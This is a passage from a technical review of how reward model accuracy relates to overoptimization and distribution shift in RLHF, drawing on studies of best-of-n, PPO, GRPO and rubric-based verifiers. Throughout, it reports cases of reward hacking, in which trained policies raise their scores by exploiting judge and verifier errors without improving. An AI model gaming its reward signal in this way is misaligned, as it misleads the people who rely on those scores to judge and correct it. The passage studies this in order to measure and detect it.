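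One control is to sort pairs into bands by the difference between their two gold rewards and compare checkpoints within each band. In the normal model, accuracy at a given true difference depends only on the errors, so harder pairs no longer distort the comparison. With human labels, the strength of the preference or the level of agreement among several annotators can stand in for the gold difference. With an answer key, researchers can fix the number of correct answers in a group, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* does. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, its reward gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

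A second control is to label fresh pairs from the current policy, train a new reward model on most of them, and test both reward models on the rest. Suppose the old model's accuracy has fallen from 72% to 66%. If a new model of the same size, trained on the same number of labels, also gets 66%, then either the pairs are harder or that kind of reward model can do no better on them, and the old labels are not the problem. If the new model gets 71%, most of the fall comes from the mismatch between old labels and new text. This is the most direct test of the distribution-shift claim, but it requires a second full set of training labels. Comparing the models' losses is also useful because retraining can reduce loss without changing accuracy, as it did for the reward model that could only count words.

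### Errors that cancel

On-policy accuracy measures how often the reward model correctly ranks two responses from the same policy to the same prompt, so any error common to both cancels. If the policy learns to open every answer with a flattering sentence, and the reward model overrates that sentence by two points, the rankings stay the same but the average error rises by two points.

Scoring pairs that contain one response from the starting policy and one from the current policy catches this. The table applies these checks to the normal model. One unit is the initial standard deviation of the true differences. The errors start with the same standard deviation, and the average gold reward never changes.

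| What has changed | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy when the true difference is 1 | Share of old–new pairs in which the new response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 84% | 50% |
| True differences halve | 65% | 84% | 50% |
| Errors double | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| Every new response is overrated by 2 | 75% | 84% | 92% |

In the last row, a gold judge would prefer the new response in only half of the old–new pairs. Neither accuracy column shows this problem.

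Ordinary optimisation can produce such an offset without any flattering sentence. Suppose that, across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, the gold reward and the reward model's error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The policy that maximises the proxy reward under a KL penalty of strength β then has an average gold reward and an average error that are each higher by 1/β, with unchanged spreads. At β = 0.5, the average gold reward has risen by 2 and the average proxy reward by 4, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. The gap between the two averages has grown by 2, but on-policy accuracy is still 75%.

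In this example, the gold reward keeps rising however far the optimization goes, and would do so even if accuracy were 65%. In the padded-answer example, the gold reward starts to fall while the reward model still ranks 86% of mixed pairs correctly. So no particular level of accuracy marks the onset of overoptimization, which depends on whether the proxy and gold rewards are still positively correlated on the policy's outputs.

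*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a run in which the reward ranked answers well but was too high on average. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the reward scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, but its average was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

### Does accuracy predict the final policy?

If inaccuracy drives overoptimization, more accurate reward models should yield better policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. They optimised the policy with best-of-n sampling, using 1,280 responses per prompt, and with PPO without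 a KL penalty. They then measured the gold reward gained by optimising against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself.

On the original RewardBench benchmark, accuracy and outcome had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The coefficients are moderate, but the 90 combinations reuse ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

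They then varied the test data to see what would improve the prediction.

| Measure of the reward model | Rank correlation with outcome, best-of-n | Rank correlation with outcome, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the benchmark's own responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on responses from the policy to be optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on responses from another model, Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
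| Accuracy with two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Using the policy's own responses made the prediction slightly better for PPO and worse for best-of-n. These responses came from the policy before optimisation, so the experiment did not test whether accuracy on a later checkpoint's outputs would have been more informative.

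The quality of the responses mattered more than which model had written them. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs with one response ranked near the top by gold reward and one in the middle. For best-of-n, it was accuracy on pairs with a middling response and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively and so pushes the policy towards highly ranked responses, where the reward model needs to be accurate. If so, average accuracy over the starting policy's outputs gives too little weight to the responses the policy will later produce.

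How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the mathematics outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics accuracy was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues think that training on one kind of prompt may affect behaviour on the others. They also rewrote a growing share of the test prompts. Simple paraphrasing barely weakened the predictions for best-of-n, but the correlation for PPO fell steadily.

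Adding responses helped a little. With a fixed total number of responses, collecting more per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage faded as the test set grew. When the number of pairwise judgments annotators would have to make was fixed instead, the extra responses still helped for best-of-n but brought no significant benefit for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also used the normal model described above to predict overoptimization from accuracy. If the errors are independent of quality, each unit of proxy reward gained should bring s²/(1 + s²) units of gold reward, which is a half at 75% accuracy and a fifth at 65%. Some of their reward models clearly departed from this prediction. Gold reward hardly declined under heavy optimization when the gold model came from the unflipped data, but it fell with nearly every proxy when the gold model came from data with 15% of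 labels flipped. Some proxies in the two cases had similar accuracy, so the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors.

A single accuracy figure taken before training is not enough to predict overoptimization. The study leaves open whether a fall in accuracy during training would predict it. It scored each reward model once per test set, and it varied the reward models by flipping labels, not by changing how well the labelled responses matched the later policy's outputs.

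### Accurate but slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason why accuracy can fail to predict the outcome of training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that gives every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.499 ranks every good response above every bad one, but it provides almost no training signal for the policy.

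Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. The training update moves each response's probability according to how far its score lies from the average, so when all the scores are close together the update nearly vanishes. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't quickly recover either, because the higher derivatives of the training objective vanish too. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is then at least

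constant × V^(−1/3).

This holds for both the gold and proxy rewards. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, and the actual time may exceed that minimum. The constant depends on the size of the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network.

A second theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly. The gold reward can also rise quickly under a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly. That model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, and the order of the others hardly matters. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because scores that are well separated on one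 policy's responses may be almost identical on another's.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training prompts whose labelled responses came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model outputs. A separate reward model provided the gold-standard scores. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model that should train the policy slowly, by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

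| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

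Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the true gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model even did better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, this advantage could reverse, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model and sometimes declined.

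After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. Much of the negative correlation comes from the deliberately slow reward model, and Razin and colleagues note that the sign can differ with other reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Variance and on-policy accuracy ranked the five learned models in the same order, so these runs can't separate their effects.

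The experiment also supports on-policy testing. Of the five reward models, the one trained with no labels on the policy's responses had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this one worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving. High variance didn't compensate for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but didn't produce the highest gold reward.

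Slow learning and overoptimization are different failures. If a reward model ranks every possible pair correctly, its scores always increase with the gold reward, so the two can't have a negative covariance on any policy's outputs. The ideal policy's gold reward therefore can't fall as the KL penalty is relaxed. Perfect accuracy rules out overoptimization in theory, but it doesn't guarantee progress within a given training budget. A weak correlation between accuracy and final quality is poor evidence against the idea that inaccuracy drives overoptimization, because some of the disappointing policies may have moved very little. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence removes much of this ambiguity. When Razin and colleagues did so, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically needed less divergence to reach a given gold reward.

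### Which mistakes count?

Accuracy gives every misranked pair the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes hardly affect training and a few speed it up. If the reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, but the bad response still scores below the policy's average, training will usually make the bad response rarer. Underrating a mediocre response can help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a reward of 1, a more common mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. Training on the correct rewards concentrated the policy on the mediocre response and stalled there, while scoring that response at −1 let the policy move directly to the best one.

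They turned this into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average. They compared it with ordinary accuracy across 13 reward models and four starting policies. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but in their main experiments the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

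They also prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect on training if the initial probability of those responses is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. The guarantee did not cover the padded answers, which started at one in a thousand and ruined the policy, because training lasted too long. A rare error can therefore be harmless early in a run but decisive later. A test on the starting policy's outputs may miss it, so later checkpoints need their own tests.

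## How much does reward model accuracy fall during training?

There is no single figure. Few studies plot on-policy accuracy against training steps, and most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers see the proxy reward rise while some measure of quality stalls or falls, and infer that the reward model has become less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues' argument implies that a fixed reward model falls behind the best available fit as the policy moves, but not by how much.

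A few studies check individual judgments against gold labels during training. In runs with a weak judge, mistakes made up a growing share of the apparent progress, but two stronger judges showed no clear decline in accuracy.

### Gaps that widen

The earliest evidence of this kind for language models comes from a 2020 study of summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. They ran PPO against an early version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties, which produced policies at various distances from the starting policy, including one with a KL divergence of about 250. For each policy, they compared the share of summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones with the share that the reward model predicted. As the policies moved further from the starting policy, the share that labellers preferred rose at first and then fell. Eventually, policies with a higher predicted share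 had a lower actual share.

This finding is about averages over whole policies. It doesn't show how often the reward model would correctly rank two summaries from the same overoptimised policy, because an error that shifted both scores equally wouldn't change their ranking.

Stiennon and colleagues also saw quality fall as the score rose when they optimized for ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. With best-of-n selection, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE has no training data, so a mismatch between old labels and new text can't explain its failure. A rising score with falling quality is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is scoring text outside its training distribution.

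In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues looked for divergence without collecting new human labels. They split their comparison data in half and trained a preference model, their term for a reward model, on each half. They optimised policies against the first model and scored the outputs with the second. The two models' average scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

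The divergence between the two models' scores shows how much the policy has exploited errors that only the first model makes. The first model's error can be written as c + u and the second's as c + v, where c is the error both models make and u and v are the errors specific to each half of the data. Optimisation against the first model raises the average of u but has no systematic effect on v. The difference between the models' average errors is the average of u minus the average of v, because c cancels. If both halves of the data led the models to overrate long answers, the policy could exploit that from the first step and the two scores would rise together.

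*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that learned to exploit its process reward model, a model that scores the intermediate steps of a task. This one estimated how likely the agent was to succeed after each action, and it was trained on only 10,000 attempts at the task. The researchers then tried several reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, but the scores from all of them increased during the agent's training. They suggested that either the policy had drifted too far from the text the reward model was trained on, or the reward model had been trained on too few attempts. Plotting the process reward against the success rate can't separate these causes, so they controlled for drift and compared reward models trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts.

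Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The same is true in the normally distributed example from the previous section, where the average proxy reward rises by 2√KL and the average gold reward by √KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward can therefore widen steadily while the proxy curve stays smooth.

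*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared PPO using a fixed reward model with PPO using one that was continually adapted to the policy's latest responses. The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied with or refused a request. The policy improved faster with the adapted reward model, and the paper infers from this that the fixed one had lost accuracy. The result fits that explanation, but adaptation may also have improved the reward model on text that the starting policy would have written.

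### A finer record of divergence

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked policies that write short stories. At each update, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a training judge picked the better one, and DPO made the winner more likely relative to the loser. The gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers had both the training judge and the gold evaluator compare the policy's stories and converted the results into Elo ratings.

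The judge's ratings diverged most clearly from the gold ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales have different zero points, so only changes within each scale are meaningful.

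Raychev and colleagues didn't report how often the judge and the gold evaluator agreed during training, because their surviving records do not reliably link verdicts to individual stories. The ratings still set a limit. On the Elo scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

By this formula, the judge would prefer a story from step 460 to one from step 320 about 72% of the time, while the gold evaluator would do so only about 15% of the time. Both can prefer the later story in at most 15% of such pairs and the earlier one in at most 28%, so they agree on at most 43%, which is worse than guessing. Before policy training began, the same kind of judge had agreed with the gold evaluator on about 83% of held-out pairs of human-written stories.

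That is a large drop, but the two accuracies are for different kinds of pairs. The 43% limit applies to pairs of stories from two different checkpoints, where an error the judge makes on all the later stories fully affects its accuracy. Its accuracy on two stories from step 460 could be much higher. The limit also depends on the fitted ratings, which are noisy. This policy's gold rating was 577 at step 450 and 502 at step 460, while the rating of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge rose from 414 to 542 over the same ten steps. A fall of 301 points is much larger than these changes, but smaller falls could be noise.

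Across the study's eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of the run, and those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60. Each peak is the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings, so the final rating would usually be lower even if true quality had levelled off. The 60-point loss could be mostly noise.

The gold evaluator may also have become less reliable, because it was trained only on stories written by people and the late outputs were unfamiliar to it too. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Readers who saw several of those stories might have rated the policy lower. Raychev and colleagues therefore describe their result as divergence from a particular learned reference and make no claim about how people would judge the stories.

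### Scores that move closer together

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the spread of a reward model's scores, which requires no gold labels. They sampled two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 randomly selected prompts and calculated the difference between their rewards. The variance of these differences shrank as reinforcement learning progressed, and they concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish between responses.

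The measurement doesn't establish that the reward model's accuracy falls during training. As a policy's responses become more alike, their scores should also move closer together, and this can happen without changing which one scores higher.

The normal model from the previous section shows how little the spread reveals. In that model, the variance of the score differences is the variance of the true differences plus the variance of the errors. Suppose both start at 1, and the total then falls to a quarter of its original value:

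| | Variance of true differences | Variance of errors | Variance of score differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Both shrink equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Errors shrink more | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 90% |
| True differences shrink more | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 60% |

The same observation is compatible with accuracy that has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Only gold labels could tell these cases apart.

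The variance of the difference between two sampled scores is twice the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied, so Dou and colleagues in effect tracked reward variance over time. The decline in reward variance can slow training even if the reward model's accuracy doesn't fall.

There is still some reason to expect measured accuracy to fall as scores move closer together. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preferences. For each validation pair, they calculated the difference in score between the response the human labeller chose and the one the labeller rejected, averaged across the ten models. They then sorted the pairs by this average, divided them into groups of 500, and asked GPT-4 to label them again.

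GPT-4 agreed with the human label 95.6% of the time on pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the chosen response, but only 54.4% of the time, barely above chance, where the average score difference was near zero. A small score difference therefore tends to mean that the responses are close enough in quality for labellers to disagree about which is better. If a trained policy mostly produces such pairs, even an excellent reward model will match the labels less often.

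In the group where the reward models most strongly favoured the rejected response, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16.4% of the time and with the reward models the rest of the time. Many of the apparent reward model errors in this data set may therefore be labelling errors. However, the data set was fixed, so the study doesn't show how the relationship changes as a policy trains.

### Calibration during a run

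*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured calibration against an answer key on the policy's own samples. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 competition mathematics problems from a training set of 5,584, for a total of 25,600 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the eight answers to the same problem.

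The reward came from a judge of about 26 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze it. They trained a second policy with a conventional judge built on the same base model and calibrated in the same way. This judge chose between two lettered options, "correct" and "incorrect", and its estimate came from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as its next output.

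| | Main judge | Conventional judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy, over 100 steps | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Expected calibration error, whole run | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Both judges consistently scored answers too low, and neither became overconfident as its policy changed. The size of the average underestimate is a lower limit on the expected calibration error, and it accounts for most of that error in both cases.

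The calibration errors in the table pool all 100 steps, which could hide a trend. If answers with a reward near 0.8 were right 70% of the time early in the run and 90% of the time later, the errors would cancel in the pooled figure. The researchers tracked the gap between reward and truth throughout training, so its stability is stronger evidence that the judge stayed accurate. However, the gap can still hide errors that cancel between answers within a step.

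The policy clearly changed during training, but the change was only a limited test of the claim about distribution shift. The policy's accuracy on a held-out set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average answer on that set grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. A policy trained directly on the answer key changed in almost the same way, reaching 76.9% and 1,049 tokens. The judge was therefore scoring the kind of answers that real improvement produces, and was never tested on a policy that had found its weaknesses.

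The conventional judge was clearly worse calibrated, yet its gap also stayed fairly steady, and the policy trained with it improved to 75.5%. Since the run did not cause the weaker judge to fail, it was not a demanding test of the stronger one. The run was also short, at 3,200 problem draws, or less than one pass through the training set.

The setup also differs from ordinary RLHF, where the reward model typically learns from the starting policy's outputs, which then change during training. This judge was calibrated on other models' answers, so the policy's text was outside its calibration data from the first step. Its calibration carried over to the new policy and stayed stable for 100 steps, but the experiment doesn't show how accurately a reward model fitted closely to one policy's early outputs would score that policy's later ones.

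The choice of problems affected the judge's calibration more than training time did. In the hard-problem run mentioned earlier (50 steps, 1,758 problems), the judge's average probability was 0.11 too high, whereas in the main run it was about 0.05 too low. Even in the hard run, the judge showed no sign of getting progressively worse, accepting 9–10% of wrong answers throughout.

A policy can deteriorate without a large change in either the average gap between its reward and its solve rate or the diversity of its text. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a frozen critic model. For all 257 steps, the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the solve rate measured by an answer checker, but accuracy on held-out problems declined. The number of times a response stated its own answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9. The entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety,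 was 0.322 at the peak and 0.314 at the end of the run. Held-out accuracy rose in the main run of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, but the gap alone would not have been enough to rule out this kind of deterioration.

### Agreement on individual judgments

Stiennon and colleagues made an early direct measurement of on-policy accuracy. Their reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from policies trained with human feedback. This figure describes policies that were already trained, so by itself it doesn't show that accuracy fell during training.

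In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised policies and about 50% on pairs from the policies trained with human feedback. ROUGE isn't trained on labels, so outdated training data can't explain the drop. The later pairs may have been harder to rank, or may have differed in ways that word overlap doesn't capture. The same could explain part of any decline in a reward model's accuracy.

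*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of individual judgments. The reward used rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A language model called the verifier checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

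Every 25 training iterations, they compared the verifier's decisions on the policy's responses to 300 test prompts with those of a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They focused on newly credited criteria, meaning those the verifier accepted at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as incorrect only if all three panel models rejected the criterion, which makes the count conservative.

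| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel on the starting policy's responses | Share of new credits that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the apparent progress was false. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 percentage points. Quality also suffered on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so an unknown part of the differences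 between runs is due to chance.

These percentages are the verifier's error rate on new credits, the decisions that changed in the policy's favour, not on all criteria. On the starting policy's medical responses, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria, but 39% of its first new credits were incorrect. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the verifier will accept, whether or not it is correct.

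The incorrect share can also rise because the policy gains fewer genuine credits, even if the number of errors stays the same. For example, if the policy gains 61 genuine credits and 39 false ones in an early interval, then 21 genuine and 39 false in a later one, the incorrect share rises from 39% to 65%. Fewer genuine gains probably explain part of the result, because the panel's own score for these policies levelled off during training.

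Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 incorrect credits by type. Across the four runs, 36% went to responses that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the response had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a response on the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

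The mix of errors stayed stable as the policy changed, which suggests that the policy mainly learned to trigger mistakes the verifier was already making. If unfamiliar text had caused new kinds of failure, the mix should have shifted, although the categories are broad and could hide finer changes. Neither verifier was trained on the starting policy's responses, so this experiment, too, doesn't test whether labels on those responses go out of date.

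Even the strong verifier's stable agreement with the panel did not guarantee better answers. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the starting one on 85.8% of medical prompts when it judged responses by the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less factually correct. The verifier applied the rubric about as reliably as before, but the rubric gave little weight to these faults.

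## Do new prompts or new responses do more damage?

Reinforcement learning changes a policy's responses but not the prompts it receives. The prompts change when a developer labels responses to one set of prompts and then trains the policy on another, or when users ask for things that no labelled prompt covered. A developer can avoid prompt shift during training by reusing the labelled prompts, but any training that works produces some response shift. Annotators can label responses to new prompts before training starts, but they have to wait until training has changed the policy to label the responses it then produces.

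An experiment that changes prompts and responses at the same time can't show how much damage each does. The bound from Tang and colleagues has separate factors for prompts and responses, but these measure how far each distribution has moved, not how accurate a real reward model remains after the change.

There is a simple reason to expect new responses to do more damage. Write a reward model's score as the sum of three parts:

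r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

The term a(x) depends only on the prompt. The term b depends only on properties of the response, such as its length or fluency, and c depends on how well the response suits the prompt. When the reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, a(x) cancels. A new prompt can therefore change the ranking only through c, while new responses can change it through both b and c.

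### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues ran what appears to be the first controlled comparison in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on summarisation data collected by Stiennon and colleagues, which resembled the model's training data. Each prompt is a text to summarise, and the two responses are summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, German or Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

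| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times as much as translating the prompts. Response translation lowered accuracy more in all three languages, to 65.2–66.4%, compared with 70.2–70.4% for prompt translation. Translating both lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, less than the 8.6-point sum of the separate drops.

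Calibration got worse with translated responses and better with translated prompts. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the expected calibration error, and equals it if the reward model was overconfident at every level of confidence. Under that assumption, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% with translated responses, so it fell by about one point while accuracy fell by nearly seven. With translated prompts, the same calculation shows that confidence fell by nearly six points while accuracy fell by only two, so the reward model became less overconfident.

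To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. At an edit rate of 25%, a sentence asking whether a relationship could be fixed came to ask whether a "juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". Accuracy fell as the edit rate rose, and again it fell further when the edits were in the responses. Translation had about the same effect as editing 15% of the words. (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the 65.7% figure to random word edits, but it comes from the translation experiment.)

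Light edits to the responses made the reward model overconfident, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy edits, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This is probably because a lightly edited summary still has features that earn it a distinctly high or low score, even if the edits have made that score wrong. Two strings of random words have few such features, so their scores are close and the reward model's confidence approaches 50%. Its accuracy is also near 50%, so its calibration error is small. A policy in training usually writes fluent text, which is more like the lightly edited summaries, on which the reward model was overconfident.

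### From translation to policy drift

An optimised policy doesn't normally switch to French or scramble its words. LeVine and colleagues say their word edits don't represent any real-world shift and that it is unclear whether the original labels still hold after heavy editing. If both summaries are gibberish, neither is better, and even a perfect reward model would match the old label only half the time. Editing the prompt leaves both summaries readable, so a reward model can still compare their general quality. The heavy edits therefore exaggerate the difference between prompt and response shifts. Translation causes a milder form of the same problem, because a clumsy translation can spoil the better summary.

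Translation also changes the responses without regard to the reward model's errors, whereas optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. Optimised responses could therefore do much more damage than translated ones that are equally far from the training data. Optimisation doesn't select prompts in this way, because the policy doesn't choose them.

The small effect of new prompts may be a sign of a weakness in the reward model. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model must have been scoring many summaries by their general qualities, the b(y) part of the score, and not by how well they matched the original post. An unusual prompt would do little to reduce such a model's accuracy, but the model would also struggle to detect a fluent summary of the wrong post.

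The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models take the prompt into account. It starts with four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. If each response is compared with the other three, one at a time, under its own prompt, a general preference for one style helps exactly as often as it hurts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 50%.

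Two public reward models from Skywork scored 70.0% and 64.7%. In tests by Malik and colleagues, where guessing would score about 25%, the same models picked the best of four responses 78.4% and 73.1% of the time on average. So the models do use the prompt, but they often miss a change in what it asks for. Translating a prompt doesn't test whether they notice such a change, because the translated prompt still asks for the same thing.

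### Responses from other language models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used more realistic shifts in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For response shift, they trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on new responses to its validation prompts. The responses came from two versions of Llama 3 8B: an instruction-tuned model, which they treat as the supervised one, and a model trained further by iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples responses, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the result. GPT-4 labelled both UltraFeedback and the new pairs. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The same group of people labelled both sets of summaries.

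In each test they compared two kinds of reward model, both built from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. An explicit reward model outputs a score, like those described so far. An implicit reward model is a policy trained with DPO, and its reward for a response is

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π_ref is the model before DPO training. A response scores highly if training has made it much more likely. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts.

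These experiments don't settle which shift does more damage. The prompt test and the response test used different training data and annotators, so their drops in accuracy aren't comparable. The news test also contained new responses, since a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post. In practice, new prompts nearly always bring new responses, even if the policy hasn't changed.

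Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on one data set and tested them on others. The table gives the accuracy of the explicit Gemma-2B reward models on three of these data sets. HH is the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues, and Arena contains conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH | Tested on Arena |
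|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Comparing reward models within a column controls for the difficulty of the test pairs. On Arena, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena itself. On HH, the same reward model was 12 points less accurate than the one trained on HH. The data sets differ in prompts, responses, annotators and size (UltraFeedback has 340,000 examples and Arena 22,000), so these results can't be attributed to prompts or responses alone. Still, two shifts that both replace an entire data set can have very different effects on accuracy.

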